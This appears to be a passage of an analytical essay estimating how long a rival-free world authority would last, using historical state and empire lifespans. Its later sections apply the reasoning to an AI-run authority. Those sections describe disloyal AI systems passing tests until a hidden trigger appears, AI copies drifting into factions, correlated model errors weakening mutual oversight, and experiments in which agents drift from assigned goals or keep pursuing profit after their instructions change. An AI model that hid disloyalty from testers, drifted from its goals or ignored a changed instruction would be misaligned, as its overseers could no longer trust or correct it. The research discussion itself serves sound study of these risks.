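More recent conflict counts don't follow the decline of conquest closely. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, a lower threshold than Fearon and Laitin's, and includes the few wars between states. Its count fell from about fifty in the early 1990s to about thirty around 2010, then rose to 61 in 2024, the highest since the series began in 1946. The 2024 conflicts took place in 36 countries, fewer than one in five of the world's total.

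Conquest was rare while the number of conflicts rose and then fell, and during most of the second rise, so its one-time decline cannot explain these swings. Conquest and civil conflict have both increased since 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. With strong substitution, we would expect internal conflict to fall as the external danger returned. This evidence is weak, because it covers only ten years and many other factors were at work, but it does not favour a high *s*.

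### Other changes after 1945

The end of the empires is the largest complication. Most of today's states did not exist in 1945, and many of the new ones were poor, with governments that barely reached the countryside. Fearon and Laitin found that the odds of a civil war were about five times higher in the first two years of independence. Suppose old states fail from within at a constant 0.1% a year and new ones at a constant 0.3%. If new states grow from none of the total to two-thirds, the average internal hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.23%. Dividing this rise by the fall in external hazard, a third of a percentage point, gives an *s* of 0.4, although no state has become more fragile.

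Decolonisation also changed what the lists included. A revolt in a French or British colony did not count as a state failure, because no state existed there, but the same conflict counted after independence. In *From Empire to Nation-State*, Wimmer and Min object that research on war usually leaves out political units other than independent states. Using data from 1816 to 2001, they argue that the change from empires to nation-states was itself a major cause of war. On their account, the creation of states caused some of the wars after 1945, and those wars would have happened even if conquest had remained common.

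The Cold War both raised and lowered the risk of states failing from within. The superpowers armed rebels, but they also paid and protected weak governments, including Mobutu's. The *Human Security Report 2005* describes an extraordinary rise in wars after 1945, most of them civil wars, and a steep decline after the Cold War ended. It attributes much of the decline to the UN's efforts to prevent and end conflicts. Both explanations, the end of the Cold War and the UN's work, leave less for the absence of conquest to explain, since borders were as fixed in 1995 as in 1985.

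The threat to territory never disappeared. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, repeats the point, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Losing an island or a border district does not end a state, so these seizures hardly affect the external hazard. They do keep governments worried about their land, which is the pressure that Atzili thinks builds states. The years since 1945 may therefore understate the effect of removing that worry completely.

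The norm against territorial conquest could also fail. Fazal warned in 2025 that it was eroding, mainly through small seizures that provoke little response, and gave Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 as an example. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, judged the norm "highly resilient" because most states still accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. Governments that expected conquest to return would have had a reason to maintain their defences, which would have held *s* down.

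Lemke disputes how much safer weak states became. He counts the collapse of central authority as a state death. In a chapter of his book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), he studies the developing world, including "territorial contenders", groups that control land without foreign recognition. After 1945, deaths became less likely for the contenders but not for the recognised states. He concludes that Fazal's result depends on including the developed world.

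This finding has two possible readings. Developing states may have faced little danger of conquest before 1945, in which case there was almost no external hazard to remove and *s* has no useful value for them. Or conquest may have become rarer for them and collapse may have taken its place, in which case *s* was near 1. Which reading is right depends on how many recognised states in the developing world fell to invaders before 1945. Colonial powers conquered many kingdoms in Africa and Asia, but those kingdoms often lacked the diplomatic recognition needed to be listed as states, so the records probably miss much of the earlier danger.

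### What range of *s* the episode allows

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the end of a state. Under Fazal's definition, the hazard of non-violent death before 1945 was about 0.15% a year, found by subtracting violent deaths from the total. A generous count gives eight such endings since 1945: Syria's short union with Egypt, Zanzibar's with Tanganyika, the merger of the two Yemens, the absorption of East Germany, and the break-up of Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Eight endings in 12,000 state-years is a hazard of about 0.07% a year, so the non-violent hazard also fell, and *s* is about −0.25.

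That figure is probably too low, because many of the earlier non-violent deaths were mergers, such as those that created Italy and Germany, and had little to do with failure from within. But even if no state had failed from within before 1945, *s* would be only 0.2. The total hazard of losing sovereignty fell by about four-fifths, and internal failure offset very little of that decline.

Atzili's argument suggests that states would fail more from within once conquest became rare, because fixed borders let weak states survive. We cannot test this with a list of states that lost their sovereignty, because such a list leaves out collapses like Somalia's.

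There is no agreed count of collapses of central authority. A broad list since 1945, running from Congo in the 1960s through Chad, Lebanon, Liberia and Somalia to Libya and Yemen, might reach 25, or 0.21% of states a year. Central authority also collapsed in Mexico, China and Russia in the 1910s. Ten such collapses in the 8,450 or so state-years between 1816 and 1945 would make the old rate 0.12% and *s* about 0.3. With no collapses before 1945, *s* would be about 0.6. The counts of 25 and ten are guesses, and changing either by five moves *s* by about 0.15. For *s* to reach 1, the list since 1945 would need more than fifty collapses.

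The ratio *s* is not informative for regimes, because the external hazard that disappeared, a third of a percentage point, is too small beside the ordinary turnover of governments. If regimes fail at 5% a year, a rise to 6% for any reason, divided by that third of a point, gives an *s* of 3.

New states could account for all of the 0.3, since the example with old and new states produced 0.4 without any change in either group. The record is therefore compatible with an *s* of about 0 for each state, and also with a higher *s* for fragile states and an *s* of 0 for sturdy ones. Atzili could reply that many of the new states survived only because nobody was allowed to conquer them, so the extra collapses are still a consequence of rare conquest. That is fair for the population of states as a whole, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular state that was sturdy while it had enemies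 will become fragile once it loses them.

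## How would one estimate the failure rate of a world authority without rivals?

One would start with the rate at which past states ended, subtract the part caused by rivals, and add whatever internal danger replaced it. With plausible numbers, a world authority would last a few centuries on average and have somewhat less than a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years. No such authority has ever existed, so every step relies on evidence from states that did have rivals.

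### How long past empires lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifetimes followed an exponential curve, as they would under a constant hazard. The fitted hazard was 0.46% a year, which gives a mean life of about 220 years.

The sample was small and stopped fourteen centuries ago. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the third millennium BC onwards and found a mean lifespan of 298 years, or a hazard of 0.34% a year. Half of them lasted at least 210 years, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with that mean implies. A standard statistical test showed no significant departure from the curve. The test is too lenient when the curve is estimated from the same data, as it was here, but the agreement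 is still close. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also finds a constant hazard, using an early list of dates by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse.

Kemp later worked with the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others on a larger list, and they found that states do become more likely to end as they get older. *The vulnerability of aging states* covers 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Kemp describes the work in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team also analysed 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. In both collections, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high. The rise remained when they left out dynasties, which often fall early through succession disputes. They used both early and late estimates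 to allow for uncertain dates. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years and never levels off in this way, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

The lists disagree partly because they include different cases. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires include Elam in ancient Iran, the Republic of Venice, and Rome and Byzantium counted as one, but he lists each Chinese dynasty separately. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out Elam and the Venetian Empire because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

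Some of the apparent ageing might also come from gaps in the records. Chroniclers were less likely to record a kingdom that lasted fifteen years than one that lasted a hundred and fifty. A list that misses many short-lived states makes young states look safer than they were, so the risk seems to rise with age. Frailty has the opposite effect, since the early loss of fragile states could hide continued ageing among the survivors after year 200.

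How the hazard changes with a state's age matters a great deal for long forecasts. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year at founding, climbs steadily to 0.8% by year 200 and stays there. The mean life is about 186 years, close to the 200 years of a state with a constant 0.5% hazard, and both states have a 37% chance of reaching year 200. But the ageing state has only a 0.06% chance of reaching year 1,000, against 0.7% for the state with a constant hazard. If the end of conquest halved the hazard at every age, the chances of reaching year 1,000 would be 2.5% and 8.2%.

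A historian who wants a simple baseline can still use a failure rate of 0.5% a year. This matches the average life of roughly 200 years in Kemp's work and is a little above the estimates by Arbesman and Ciliberti. It may be too low for a world authority that is already old or that lasts for many centuries.

### A Gompertz curve for territory

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that the human hazard of death grows by a constant percentage each year. If a world authority aged in this way, with an internal hazard that started at 0.25% a year and doubled every 200 years, it would have less than one chance in a billion of lasting a millennium.

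Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, a preprint from August, fitted a related curve to fourteen empires, from the early Caliphate to Nazi Germany. Their curve describes how much territory an empire holds, which is a different matter from its chance of ending. If *x* is the territory and *t* is the time since it peaked, then

d*x*/d*t* = *r x* (1 − exp(*αt*))

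Before the peak, *t* is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire grows at a rate of up to *r*. After the peak, the bracket turns negative and keeps falling, so the empire shrinks faster and faster. Roman and colleagues interpret the growing term as the burden of administering, coordinating and defending the territory, and call it the "chronophage", or time-eater. *α* is the yearly growth of that burden.

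They support this reading with outside figures for three of the empires. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7% a year, against a fitted *α* of 7%. Spending by the Qing dynasty in China rose by about 2% a year, against an *α* of 1.6%. For Nazi Germany they use the square root of national output, which grew by about 3% a year, against an *α* of 2.7%. But they use a different measure of the burden each time, and with that much freedom it isn't hard to find something that grows by a few per cent a year.

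The equation also doesn't quite match their explanation, which attributes the burden to scale. In the equation, the burden grows only with time, whatever the empire's size. This difference matters for a world authority, which would have no more territory to take. A burden that comes from size could level off once expansion stopped, but one that comes from age would eventually overwhelm even an authority whose territory never changed.

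The preprint doesn't give a failure rate, for several reasons:

- The curve applies only to empires that kept one set of institutions, expanded persistently, dominated their region while they rose, and treated early conquests as cheap to absorb. On these grounds Roman and colleagues set aside eight others, including Rome, Byzantium, the Ottomans and Ming China. They exclude Rome partly because of its long plateau, so their sample can't show how common long plateaus are.
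- They smoothed out some abrupt losses, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, and a fall in the Mongol Empire from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year. Sudden losses of this kind are what a hazard is meant to count.
- Ciliberti's larger sample shows a different pattern. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they suddenly ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank first.

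The wartime cases are the most informative about competing risks. Foreign coalitions destroyed Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and Napoleonic France, and Roman and colleagues accept that this resistance drove the decline, partly by raising the internal burden. Yet a curve based on a single internal mechanism fits these empires about as well as it fits the others. As in Tsiatis's proof, we cannot infer from a good fit what would have happened without the rivals.

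### What share of endings were conquests?

Nobody seems to have counted how many premodern states ended by conquest. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge describes MOROS, Kemp's collection of more than 440 states, as the largest dataset of state lifespans. It gives start and end dates, but Kemp lists coding the causes of the endings as future work. A recorded ending may be a total collapse, a coup, a change of dynasty, or a change of form such as Rome's move from republic to empire.

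In a count based on Fazal's list, 35 of the 50 state deaths since 1816 were violent, or 70%. The share is much lower if coups and changes of dynasty also count as endings, since regimes mostly fall to insiders. A reasonable range for the share of endings due to conquest is 30 to 70%, with 50% as a convenient midpoint, but this range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The share would stay in dispute even if somebody coded every case. The general Odoacer, who deposed the last emperor in the west in 476, was both a foreigner and an insider because he commanded mostly Germanic troops in Roman service. Timur sacked Delhi in 1398, when its sultanate was already breaking up, and Roman and colleagues treat the invasion as speeding up an existing decline.

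Scholars also disagree about how much the final shock matters when a state collapses. *The vulnerability of aging states* calls conquest and coups proximate causes, and argues that the ability to withstand them is equally important. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, who worked on that study, told Washington State University that outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Ciliberti, by contrast, thinks invasions, climate crises and natural disasters are the more likely causes of a large empire's collapse. He has no data on the causes themselves, but infers that something rare and external was at work because a model without shocks fits the growth of short-lived empires well.

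This dispute can lead to double counting. Suppose half of all endings are conquests, but two in five of the conquered states were about to collapse anyway. A historian can record this as a conquest share of 50% with an *s* of 0.4, or reclassify those cases as internal failures, which gives a conquest share of 30% with an *s* of 0. If the total hazard is 0.5% a year, either method leaves a hazard of 0.35% a year once conquest ends, and a mean life of 286 years. A historian who lowers the share to 30% and also sets *s* to 0.4 counts the same weakness twice and gets a mean life of 244 years.

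The conquest share and the total hazard must also come from the same list. Adding coups to a list lowers the share of conquests and raises the total hazard, without changing the chance of being conquered. Multiplying the 30% share from a list that includes coups by the 0.5% hazard from a list that excludes them would therefore underestimate the danger from conquest.

### Choosing a value for *s*

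The record since 1945 suggests an *s* near 0 for the loss of sovereignty and perhaps 0.3 to 0.6 for the collapse of central authority, though much of the second estimate may come from new and poor states. The value could plausibly be below 0 for an authority whose rivals had been draining its resources or arming its rebels.

Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, give a theoretical reason to expect substantial internal danger even without rivals. In their model, several factions contribute to a common pool and divide it according to their political power. Powerful factions receive more, which makes them more powerful still. A faction that rebels suffers a loss but gains future political power. Eventually the weakest factions receive so little that they do better by rebelling. Each rebellion shrinks the pool, which can lead another faction to rebel, so the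 state collapses quickly. Power then evens out, and the factions form a state again.

In Lawson and Oak's model, the state is therefore least stable when its leaders are most powerful. The model includes no foreign enemy, so it would fit a newly victorious world authority well. But Lawson and Oak tested it by varying its assumptions rather than by comparing it with data. They chose their historical examples, including the revolts that followed Rome's expansion, for their resemblance to the model.

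The model also does not determine *s*. Cycles of union and collapse appeared at every valid price of rebellion. If an enemy mainly raises that price, collapse would occur with or without the enemy, though the enemy's presence or absence could change how often.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that removing one risk lowers the total by an amount that depends on how far it overlaps with the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conquest and internal collapse each have a 20% chance of striking a state within a century. Eliminating conquest would cut the total risk from 40% to 20% if the two never struck the same state, but would leave it at 20% if they always struck together.

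| How the two dangers are related | Chance that the state ends | Chance without conquest | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never threaten the same state | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| They are independent | 36% | 20% | 16 points |
| They always threaten the same states | 20% | 20% | 0 |

In total overlap, invaders take only states that were about to fall anyway. Ord's point is a useful warning against adding up separate estimates of danger and then subtracting one of them. But overlap alone can't push *s* above 1.

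### Working out the estimate

The running example has a total hazard of 0.5% a year, half of it from conquest. Once rivals disappear, its prospects over a thousand years look like this:

| *s* | Hazard without rivals, per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.125% | 800 years | 29% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 years | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.375% | 267 years | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% |
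| 1.5 | 0.625% | 160 years | 0.2% |

The mean life in the table varies by a factor of five, but the chance of lasting a millennium varies by a factor of about 150. Caplan's highest estimate for a totalitarian world government requires a hazard almost as low as that in the top row.

The share of endings caused by conquest matters most when *s* is low. With *s* at 0, the mean life is 286 years and the chance of lasting a millennium is 3.0% if conquest causes 30% of endings, compared with 667 years and 22% if it causes 70%. With *s* at 1, the share makes no difference, because internal failures replace every conquest. A high share also limits how far below 0 *s* can go. If conquest causes 70% of endings, the internal hazard is 0.15% a year, and any *s* below about −0.43 would make it negative.

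The baseline matters about as much. If the baseline is Ciliberti's mean of 298 years, half the endings are external and *s* is 0, a rival-free authority would last about 600 years on average and have a 19% chance of reaching 1,000 years.

Removing conquest alone only doubles the mean life in this example, because *p* is one half and the mean life grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). People who call a singleton permanent sometimes have much longer periods in mind. A mean life of a million years needs a hazard of 0.0001% a year, which is 99.98% below the original 0.5%. Removing conquest lowers the hazard only to 0.25%, all of it internal. The internal hazard would then have to fall to 1/2,500 of that level, which means an *s* of −0.9996.

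Anyone who expects an institution to last a million years must therefore expect that revolts, coups, successions and decay will not end it. The absence of rivals could justify that expectation only if rivals had caused practically all such events and decay. Otherwise, the expectation would have to depend on some new means of preventing internal failure, such as the surveillance and mind control that Bostrom mentions.

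### Averaging over what is unknown

Nobody knows *s*, so an estimate has to combine several values, by calculating the chance of survival under each and then averaging those chances. If *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the authority faces a hazard of either 0.25% or 0.5% a year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 8.2% at the lower hazard and 0.7% at the higher, which average to 4.4%. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.375% a year and a 2.4% chance of survival, which is too low.

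Averaging the hazards always understates long-run survival, because as the hazard rises, the chance of survival falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The error grows with time. Over ten thousand years, using the average hazard gives a survival probability more than 100,000 times too low, though both this estimate and the correct figure are tiny.

Someone who thinks *s* most likely lies between 0 and 0.5 might give the five rows of the table weights of 10%, 35%, 35%, 15% and 5%, from top to bottom, which implies a 6.7% chance of lasting a millennium. More than two-fifths of that chance comes from the top row, which has only a tenth of the weight. Such a forecast therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks it is that rivals were causing much of the internal danger, and much less on whether *s* is 1 or 1.5.

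The mean life is even more sensitive to unlikely possibilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the authority finds a way to cut its hazard to 0.0001%, and otherwise *s* is 0 or 1 with equal odds. Its mean life rises from 300 years to about 10,300, but half of such authorities would still fail within about 195 years. Stating the chance of lasting a century or a millennium instead avoids this problem.

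Uncertainty about the hazard also makes long survival informative. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, describes Lindy's law, the idea that the longer a non-perishable thing has lasted, the longer it can expect to last. This is hard to reconcile with a hazard that rises with age, but a similar effect appears when the hazard is constant and observers don't know what it is. With even odds on *s* at the start, an authority that survived for a thousand years would have a 92% chance of being one with *s* at 0. It would be no sturdier than at the start, but observers would have better evidence of which kind it was.

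### Problems with using past states

Every state in these datasets had rivals, which could affect how the hazard changes with age as well as its size. Ciliberti argues that an old empire is no safer than a young one because empires compete for the same resources. He refers to the Red Queen effect in biology, in which a species that keeps improving gains no lasting advantage because its competitors are improving too. If that is why the hazard is constant, we have no reason to expect a constant hazard for a world authority. It might become safer as it learned to govern, or more fragile as it stopped adapting, and we can't tell which from the records of competing empires.

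According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer's team left out recent states partly because most still exist, and partly because the dynamics of modern states have become fundamentally different. A world authority would presumably have modern communications, weapons and medicine, so the newest states would be the most relevant for estimating its failure rate, but their lifetimes are not yet known.

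Past competition also selected which states lasted long enough to supply the evidence. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated that the effective number of separate political entities, weighted by area, fell from close to a million to 24 over five thousand years, and extrapolated the trend to a single world polity around the year 4000. A state that won this long competition would not be a random sample of past states. It might be unusually sturdy, in which case the historical average would overstate its risk of failure. But it would have won through its ability to beat rivals, which would be of little use once none remained. It might also have absorbed its rivals' peoples along with their territory, turning an external danger into an internal one. A world authority formed by treaty would have a different weakness, because its members might keep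 their own armies.

Scale is another problem. NZCity, a New Zealand news site, reports that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average in Kemp's work, which is a hazard of about 0.65% a year. If half of that hazard is external and *s* is 0, a rival-free authority would have a 4% chance of lasting a millennium instead of 8.2%. Size itself may explain little of the difference, since some of the largest empires, like the Mongol one, grew very fast by conquest and had little time to build a common administration. Applying any relationship between size and hazard to a world authority would also mean extrapolating far beyond the observed range, because the Earth's land area is about four times that of the British Empire at its height.

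The estimate also depends on what counts as the end of a world authority. Many endings in Kemp's data are coups or changes of ruling house that left the same territory under one government. If a general overthrew the world's rulers and took their place, the regime would end, but the world would still have a single authority without rivals. If only one internal failure in three broke up the authority, then with *s* at 0 the hazard of a break-up would be 0.083% a year, and the mean time until one would be 1,200 years. The authority would have a 43% chance of getting through a millennium without a break-up, while the regime would have an 8.2% chance of lasting that long.

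## Would the same reasoning apply to a world authority run by AI?

The method would still apply, but past failure rates would be a much weaker guide, because advanced AI might remove several internal causes of failure along with the external one. Thousands of copies of one system could also all make the same mistake, a danger that human governments hardly face.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) argue that a world authority run by AI could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution of AGI systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep pursuing its original aims until an outside force stopped it. They claim that this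 is feasible, but not that it is likely. They also assume that developers will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### Removing the causes one at a time

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have failed, and explain how AGI could remove each one. The first is foreign intervention. A world government would have no neighbour to invade it. It would also have no neighbour to show its leaders a better way of life, as Caplan argued happened with Communist officials.

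The second cause is ageing and death. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would protect them against accidents and assassins. Removing this cause alone might add little time in power. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. But removing several causes together adds much more time than the sum of the separate gains, so the four-year figure is only weak evidence against the whole argument.

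The third is technological and social change. Farming favoured hierarchy, for instance, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes upset a government only when its opponents are close enough in strength to overtake it. An authority that already dominated the world and could build as many loyal AI systems as it needed would be too far ahead of its opponents for this to happen.

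The last risk is rebellion. A coup needs soldiers or officials who join it or stand aside, and AI systems loyal to the institution would do neither. The authority would still have to watch everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. Assigning one AI guard to each person, day and night, would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, for a total of roughly seven times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the yearly cost per person would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, and that it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space without permission.

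Natural disasters would still threaten a world authority run by AI. Ord estimates that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying or permanently crippling civilisation this century, or about 0.0001% a year. If this were the only risk, the mean lifetime would be a million years. An AI civilisation might do better, because it would not need crops or sunlight to survive the dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano.

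The removal of each cause could bring in another danger, or keep the old one in a new form.

| Past cause of failure | How AGI might remove it | What might take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | There are no foreign powers | Conflict between parts of the authority |
| Ageing and death | Systems persist, and operators can restore earlier versions | Flaws in the first version persist too |
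| Technological and social change | The authority stays far ahead, or halts change | Failure to adapt when a shock comes |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI does the work of soldiers and police | A fault in that AI, or a takeover by whoever can alter it |

Finnveden and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, which matters a great deal over such long periods. Suppose some unlisted cause ends states at a rate of 0.01% a year. Among past states with a total hazard of 0.5% a year, it would account for one ending in fifty, and historians could easily have attributed those few to something else. If every other cause were removed, this one would limit the mean life to 10,000 years. The historical record cannot rule out such a cause, because conquest, coups and revolts ended nearly all states first.

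If the argument is right, the internal hazard *s* would fall almost to zero, as a mean life of a million years requires. But the technology would cause this drop, not the absence of rivals, so the argument gives no reason to expect a low *s* for an authority run by people.

### Factions among copies

In the earlier example, a faction got 5 from sharing power and could expect 7 from seizing it. Seizing power was tempting because each faction cared who ruled. Two AI systems that only want a certain treaty kept would gain nothing by overthrowing each other, since the treaty holds either way and the struggle wastes resources. Copies of human minds would be less peaceful. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of one person could conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

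Identical copies also start to differ once they begin work, because they have to learn facts and adjust their rules of thumb. If developers could store a system's goals apart from everything else it knows, keeping them unchanged would mostly require reliable storage. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AGI turns out the same way, new experience might shift its goals. Random shifts would leave a few systems with different goals, and the rest could outvote them. The danger is that many systems have the same experience, such as policing the same rebellious region, and become a faction because their goals shift in the same direction.

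In replies to readers of the paper, Finnveden suggested that random errors might act like cancer, splitting a coordinated whole into "squabbling factions" that a united enemy could easily conquer. An institution with rivals would therefore have an incentive to prevent errors even if it did not care about its founding values. A singleton would lose that incentive, so on his reasoning *s* could be above 0 for AI too.

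One remedy is to have a central source interpret the institution's goals, while every other system aims to do what that source wants. Separate parts would then be less likely to develop their own interpretations. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that this creates a single point of failure, and propose having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts on the result. Centralising an authority reduces the risk from factions but increases the risk from a mistake at the centre.

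### Testing without an enemy

An AI authority might be immune to complacency, because an AI guard doesn't get bored. Finnveden and colleagues describe how such an authority could keep checking itself. It would often reset its systems to a well-tested state and simulate crises far more often than quiet days. Copies that had learned little since their last reset would supervise those with more experience. Because the testers would be as capable as the systems they tested, they would usually notice any clue that a scenario was a test.

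Testers can't rehearse every situation an AI system might meet. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't produce them to see how it would respond. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it met something that unusual, and would also inspect its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. They think it more likely than not that such inspection could work well if the institution chose its AI designs partly to make this easier.

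The authority would also choose how much testing to do. A reader asked Finnveden whether a singleton might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. He answered that it would have so many resources that safety would take only a small share of them, but he allowed that an authority that discounted the distant future might not think even that share worthwhile. So complacency could take the form of a decision to devote too few resources to safety, even if vigilance never lapsed.

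A rival also finds weaknesses that the defender has missed, and competition inside the authority might do the same. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that a world that controls its own direction can still set up competition on purpose, as when businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes. He distinguishes this from uncontrolled competition, which might gradually change what digital minds value until the world had moved in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

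Deliberate competition would reveal some faults but not all. The authority writes the rules and judges the results, so no contest would correct a fault in its own judgement. Letting a competitor replace it would make the competition real but also dangerous. Provinces strong enough to experiment posed the same difficulty, because they were also strong enough to secede.

### Fixed goals and new knowledge

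An authority can keep its goals and still learn, as a doctor can adopt a new drug while still wanting patients to recover. Applying those goals is harder in cases the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goals as one or more minds, which the institution could start afresh to judge each hard case. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the original goals would be influencing them.

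An institution that feared drift could forbid any line of thought that led its AI systems to disagree. Finnveden and colleagues write that, in the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and then technological and social change altogether. One reader doubted that any filter could catch every argument that exploited a flaw in the system's reasoning. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AIs narrow jobs and letting none do anything that looked like ethics, but added that this seemed a bad idea.

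Stagnation would be risky for an AI authority if the world kept changing. If a serious shock came once every thousand years, the authority would have to survive 999 out of every 1,000 shocks to reach a mean life of a million years, even if nothing else could end it. If it had stopped learning, it would have to do this with only the knowledge it had when it stopped. It would eventually also need to leave the Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable within a few billion years. Finnveden and colleagues nonetheless think stagnation is the easiest way to last millions of years, and they may be right if the authority has already prepared for every shock that matters.

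The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different concern in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future. Moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' views, and it could lose this source if the people in power can choose the values of the beings that come after them, most of whom would probably be AI. Hanson had a similar worry about selection between societies, but he was concerned with customs that harm a group, while MacAskill is concerned with moral mistakes that might harm nobody in power.

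### Mistakes that every copy shares

Most of these safeguards rely on copies that check, outvote or replace each other, so they work only if the copies don't all fail together. Finnveden calculated how well copying would protect stored data over a billion years, assuming a typical error rate for computer memory. With no spare copies, a given bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies of each bit and a daily majority vote, a petabyte would still collect about a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

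This calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. If one error in a million affected all five copies of a bit at once, the petabyte would gain a wrong bit about every eight days. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Keeping copies in distant places protects against meteors, but not against a flaw in the reasoning that every copy uses.

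Suppose five AI judges each get 5% of hard cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a flaw they all share, the majority is wrong in about 2.5%, more than twenty times as often. Adding more judges would not bring the figure below 2.5%.

Such errors can overlap even between current language models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, because an unlikely event makes them all wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by measuring how often two models pick the same answer when both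 are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, and warns that counting providers therefore overstates a system's diversity. It adds that agents that are too similar may be poor at overseeing each other.

These measurements concern wrong answers, so they don't show that models would share a flaw in their goals. But an authority made up of copies of one system would presumably be more uniform than products from rival companies, and so more exposed to any shared flaw. It could use several designs instead, but these might interpret its goals differently, which would bring back the danger of factions. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about outside threats, because centralised power might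 let a single hack do worldwide damage that it otherwise couldn't.

### What experiments on goal drift show

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep to their goals over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of its portfolio, then exposed it to news and emails that favoured profit. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but all the models drifted to some extent. Wording the goal more strongly reduced the drift. The models also copied earlier patterns more as the record of their own work grew.

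In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and found that newer models did better. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older one, showed practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the settings. An AI authority that handed work from older systems to newer ones might therefore pass on old mistakes, much as a new official learns the habits of the office. Resetting the new system would not help if the mistakes came from records it had to read.

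Some models also made the opposite mistake. When the researchers changed the instructions halfway through, from making profits to cutting emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. A system that never changes its goal may be ignoring a legitimate instruction.

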